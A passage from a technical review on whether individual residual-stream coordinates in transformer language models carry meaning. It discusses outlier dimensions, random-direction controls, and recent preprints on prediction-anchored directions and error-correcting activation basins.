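|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
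| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked just as meaningful as coordinates. Their patterns were also about equally strong, covering on average 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for coordinates. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. A random sample of 25 coordinates has about a 94% chance of missing both of BERT's best-known outliers, so the study mainly describes ordinary coordinates. The argument from outliers would have to extend to these ordinary coordinates to justify reading them one by one.

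Much of the illusion arises because sentences on similar topics form clusters. If a dataset has 100 topics with 1,000 sentences each, suppose that along a random direction the topic averages have a standard deviation of 1 and the sentences within a topic have a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest topic average is then typically about 2.5 and the next about 2.15. The ten highest sentences of the top topic score above about 3.2, which only about one in 5,000 sentences of the next topic would reach. Nearly all of the ten highest sentences in the dataset therefore share a topic, although the direction was random. With a different set of topics, they would share a different one.

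Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy, so each dataset occupies its own region of the space. For directions with a visible pattern, the top examples resembled one another nearly as much as they resembled their closest neighbors in the full space. This suggests that the patterns come from local clusters rather than from a concept that increases along the direction. The annotators also contributed, with one finding patterns about 56% of the time and another finding more than one pattern per set.

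Some coordinates had a consistent relationship with particular words. The researchers divided each coordinate's range of values into fifths and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. This held for 23–30% of coordinate-word pairs within a single dataset but for only 1.9% across all four. By chance, it would happen in 1.7% of pairs in one dataset and almost never in all four, so chance doesn't explain the 1.9%. But the researchers report these figures only for coordinates, and many of the words were very common, such as "is" and "can", so random directions could well give similar results.

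### Coordinates with a known role

Researchers have identified the role of some individual coordinates, and most of these are outliers. In LLaMA2-7B, coordinates 1415 and 2533 carry the massive activations that help create attention sinks. The description "large at the first token and the first period or line break" fits both coordinates well.

Even so, the individual coordinate is not a natural unit here. Rotating this pair of axes by 45 degrees changes a sink's values from 2,600 and −1,500 to about 2,900 and 780, while ordinary tokens still have values near zero. Both new axes therefore identify sinks just as well as the original coordinates do. The model uses a vector with fixed proportions, so the two coordinates carry the same information.

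As a second example, the 36 outlier coordinates that Macocco and colleagues studied in Pythia-12B share one role, favoring common words, rather than each having its own meaning.

The best-documented coordinate is number 275 in a GPT-2-sized model with 768 coordinates. If the whole normalized activation lies on it, the model gives each token a probability close to its frequency in the training text, regardless of context. This is a sensible guess when the model is uncertain. MLP neurons can push the coordinate further below zero in ambiguous contexts and back up when the context makes the next token clear.

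This role developed within the first 600 training steps, probably from an accident of initialization. The word "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, and its random starting value on coordinate 275 was −3.7, which pulled the average over all tokens down to −0.22. In the first step, the output weights of words that often follow "the" became more negative on that coordinate. In the second, the MLP neurons began to push activations in the same direction, and 98% of activations moved further below zero. Each change then reinforced the other. The model had no output bias, which could have learned the overall token frequencies and made the coordinate less useful.

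Coordinate 275 is the best case for reading coordinates one by one, but it captures only part of how the model represents token frequency. The single vector that best reproduces token frequencies has about half of its magnitude on coordinate 275 and a quarter each on coordinates 360 and 573. Coordinate 360 gives somewhat more weight to tokens that start a document, and 573 to tokens that continue a word. A researcher who examined only coordinate 275 would have found the general link to token frequency but missed these differences.

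Some autoencoder features also align with outlier dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues found one that reads mainly from an outlier dimension, and the researchers who trained a small model with both Adam and SGD mention early evidence of such alignment but give no measurements. This is weak evidence that each outlier dimension has a single meaning, because squared error rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing large values whatever they represent.

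### From a few coordinates to thousands

The known cases are a tiny share of all coordinates: 2 of 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B, 36 of 5,120 in Pythia-12B and 3 of 768 in the GPT-2-sized model. They are also unrepresentative, because researchers noticed them for their extreme values, which the other coordinates lack. In the GPT-2-sized model, no other coordinate appeared to develop in the same way.

Adam scales the updates for every coordinate, so it might align small features with the axes as well as large ones, and a kurtosis near 3 wouldn't rule this out. If such alignment were common, coordinates should have been easier to describe than random directions in Cunningham and colleagues' test, but they weren't, at least in a model with 70 million parameters. No one seems to have repeated the comparison at the size of Llama, so widespread alignment remains possible there, but the outliers don't make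 it likely.

### Privilege that depends on content or regions

Two recent proposals offer ways to look for privileged structure in the residual stream without assuming fixed axes. Guda (2026), in a forum post about the preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses the direction defined by the output weights of the token the model is about to predict, so the direction changes with the prediction. Guda removes this direction from the activation and divides the rest into groups of principal components, from high to low variance.

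Guda then tested what each group does in ten models. While each model continued a story, Guda scrambled the activation within one group at every step by applying a fixed random rotation at about 70% of the network's depth.

| Group scrambled | Average position of the first changed token | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 1.2 | 42.3% |
| Next-highest variance | 5.6 | 8.8% |
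| Random 12-dimensional subspace | 22.9 | 1.5% |

For example, after scrambling the highest-variance group, Llama no longer simply continued a story about a spacecraft but first offered to help with it.

These results show that some directions matter much more than others, but they don't show that the prediction is the reason. A random rotation changes a group by an amount proportional to the group's length, so scrambling a high-variance group moves the activation further. That alone could explain the order in the table. Guda acknowledges that the random subspace is not a clean control and suggests anchoring the analysis on other tokens to see whether the geometric results hold.

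Guda also finds that the prediction direction lies at 84–87 degrees from the main axes of variance. This is less surprising than it sounds, because in 4,096 dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are within a degree or two of 90. For now, Guda's idea is an interesting hypothesis from a single-author preprint, without the control that would best test it.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that the privileged objects are regions of activation space. Their preprint covers Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To explore the area around an activation x, they follow a circle of constant length,

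‖x‖·(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x rescaled to length one and u is a perpendicular direction of length one. They pass each point on the circle through one or more layers and measure how much its length grows and how quickly the output changes with the angle θ.

They found that activations from real text are surrounded by regions where length grows only moderately and nearby points stay close together. They call these regions basins because later layers tend to bring slightly altered activations back toward them. Circles through two real activations usually crossed a zone of rapid change between them, so the two activations were in separate basins.

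Their controls are relevant to reading coordinates individually. In one, they shuffled each coordinate's values independently across activations, which preserved each coordinate's exact distribution, including any outliers, but not the combinations of values found in real text. In another, they drew activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

The models responded differently to these artificial activations than to real ones. Length growth alone distinguished real activations from the normally distributed ones with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 at each model's best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shuffled activations were even easier to distinguish. Whether later layers process an activation like a real one therefore depends on how its coordinates combine, which a list of each coordinate's separate effects would omit.

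The preprint doesn't show that coordinates are unimportant, because the circles ran in random directions rather than specifically along the axes. Several experiments also removed all context except the beginning-of-sequence token. But the shuffling result is hard to reconcile with treating the residual stream as thousands of separate signals.

### When to inspect a coordinate

A coordinate is worth inspecting individually when its mean or variance is extreme, when a few tokens have massive activations on it, or when a probe or steering vector depends heavily on it. The purpose is usually to diagnose a problem. A researcher can check whether the coordinate's values vary with position, punctuation or token frequency, and whether replacing them with their average changes the model's predictions.

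To support a claim about what a coordinate means, a researcher should also look at its whole range of values, not only the top ten examples, and test the description on a different dataset from the one used to write it. In BERT, a description of coordinate 221 based on Quora questions would have failed on the first Wikipedia sentences.

The description should also fit better than descriptions of random directions do. For ordinary coordinates, the random directions should leave out the outliers, because otherwise most of them will contain part of the same large signal. Let O be the set of m outlier coordinates, chosen on separate data, and list those coordinates first. The control activations are then

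x′ = (x_O, R·x_rest),

where R is a random orthogonal matrix of size d − m. This keeps the outliers in place and replaces each ordinary coordinate with a random mixture of ordinary coordinates. The researcher scores the original and mixed coordinates in the same way, without the annotators knowing which is which, and repeats this with several matrices R. If a dominant direction is spread over many coordinates, it has to be removed first, because it would otherwise affect both sets.

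Averages can hide a few meaningful coordinates, so the comparison should also test whether the highest-scoring 1% of the original coordinates score higher than the highest-scoring 1% of the mixtures. Comparing the best coordinate with an average random direction would be unfair, because the best of 4,000 random directions can look meaningful too.

Outlier coordinates need different controls, depending on the question:

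| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Is this coordinate the right unit, or is a group of outliers? | Rotate the outlier coordinates among themselves and see whether the description fits the new axes equally well |
| Does the model depend on this coordinate in particular? | Make an equally large change along other directions with similar variance |
| Does the model use the coordinate's variation or only its size? | Replace its values with the average for the same token position |
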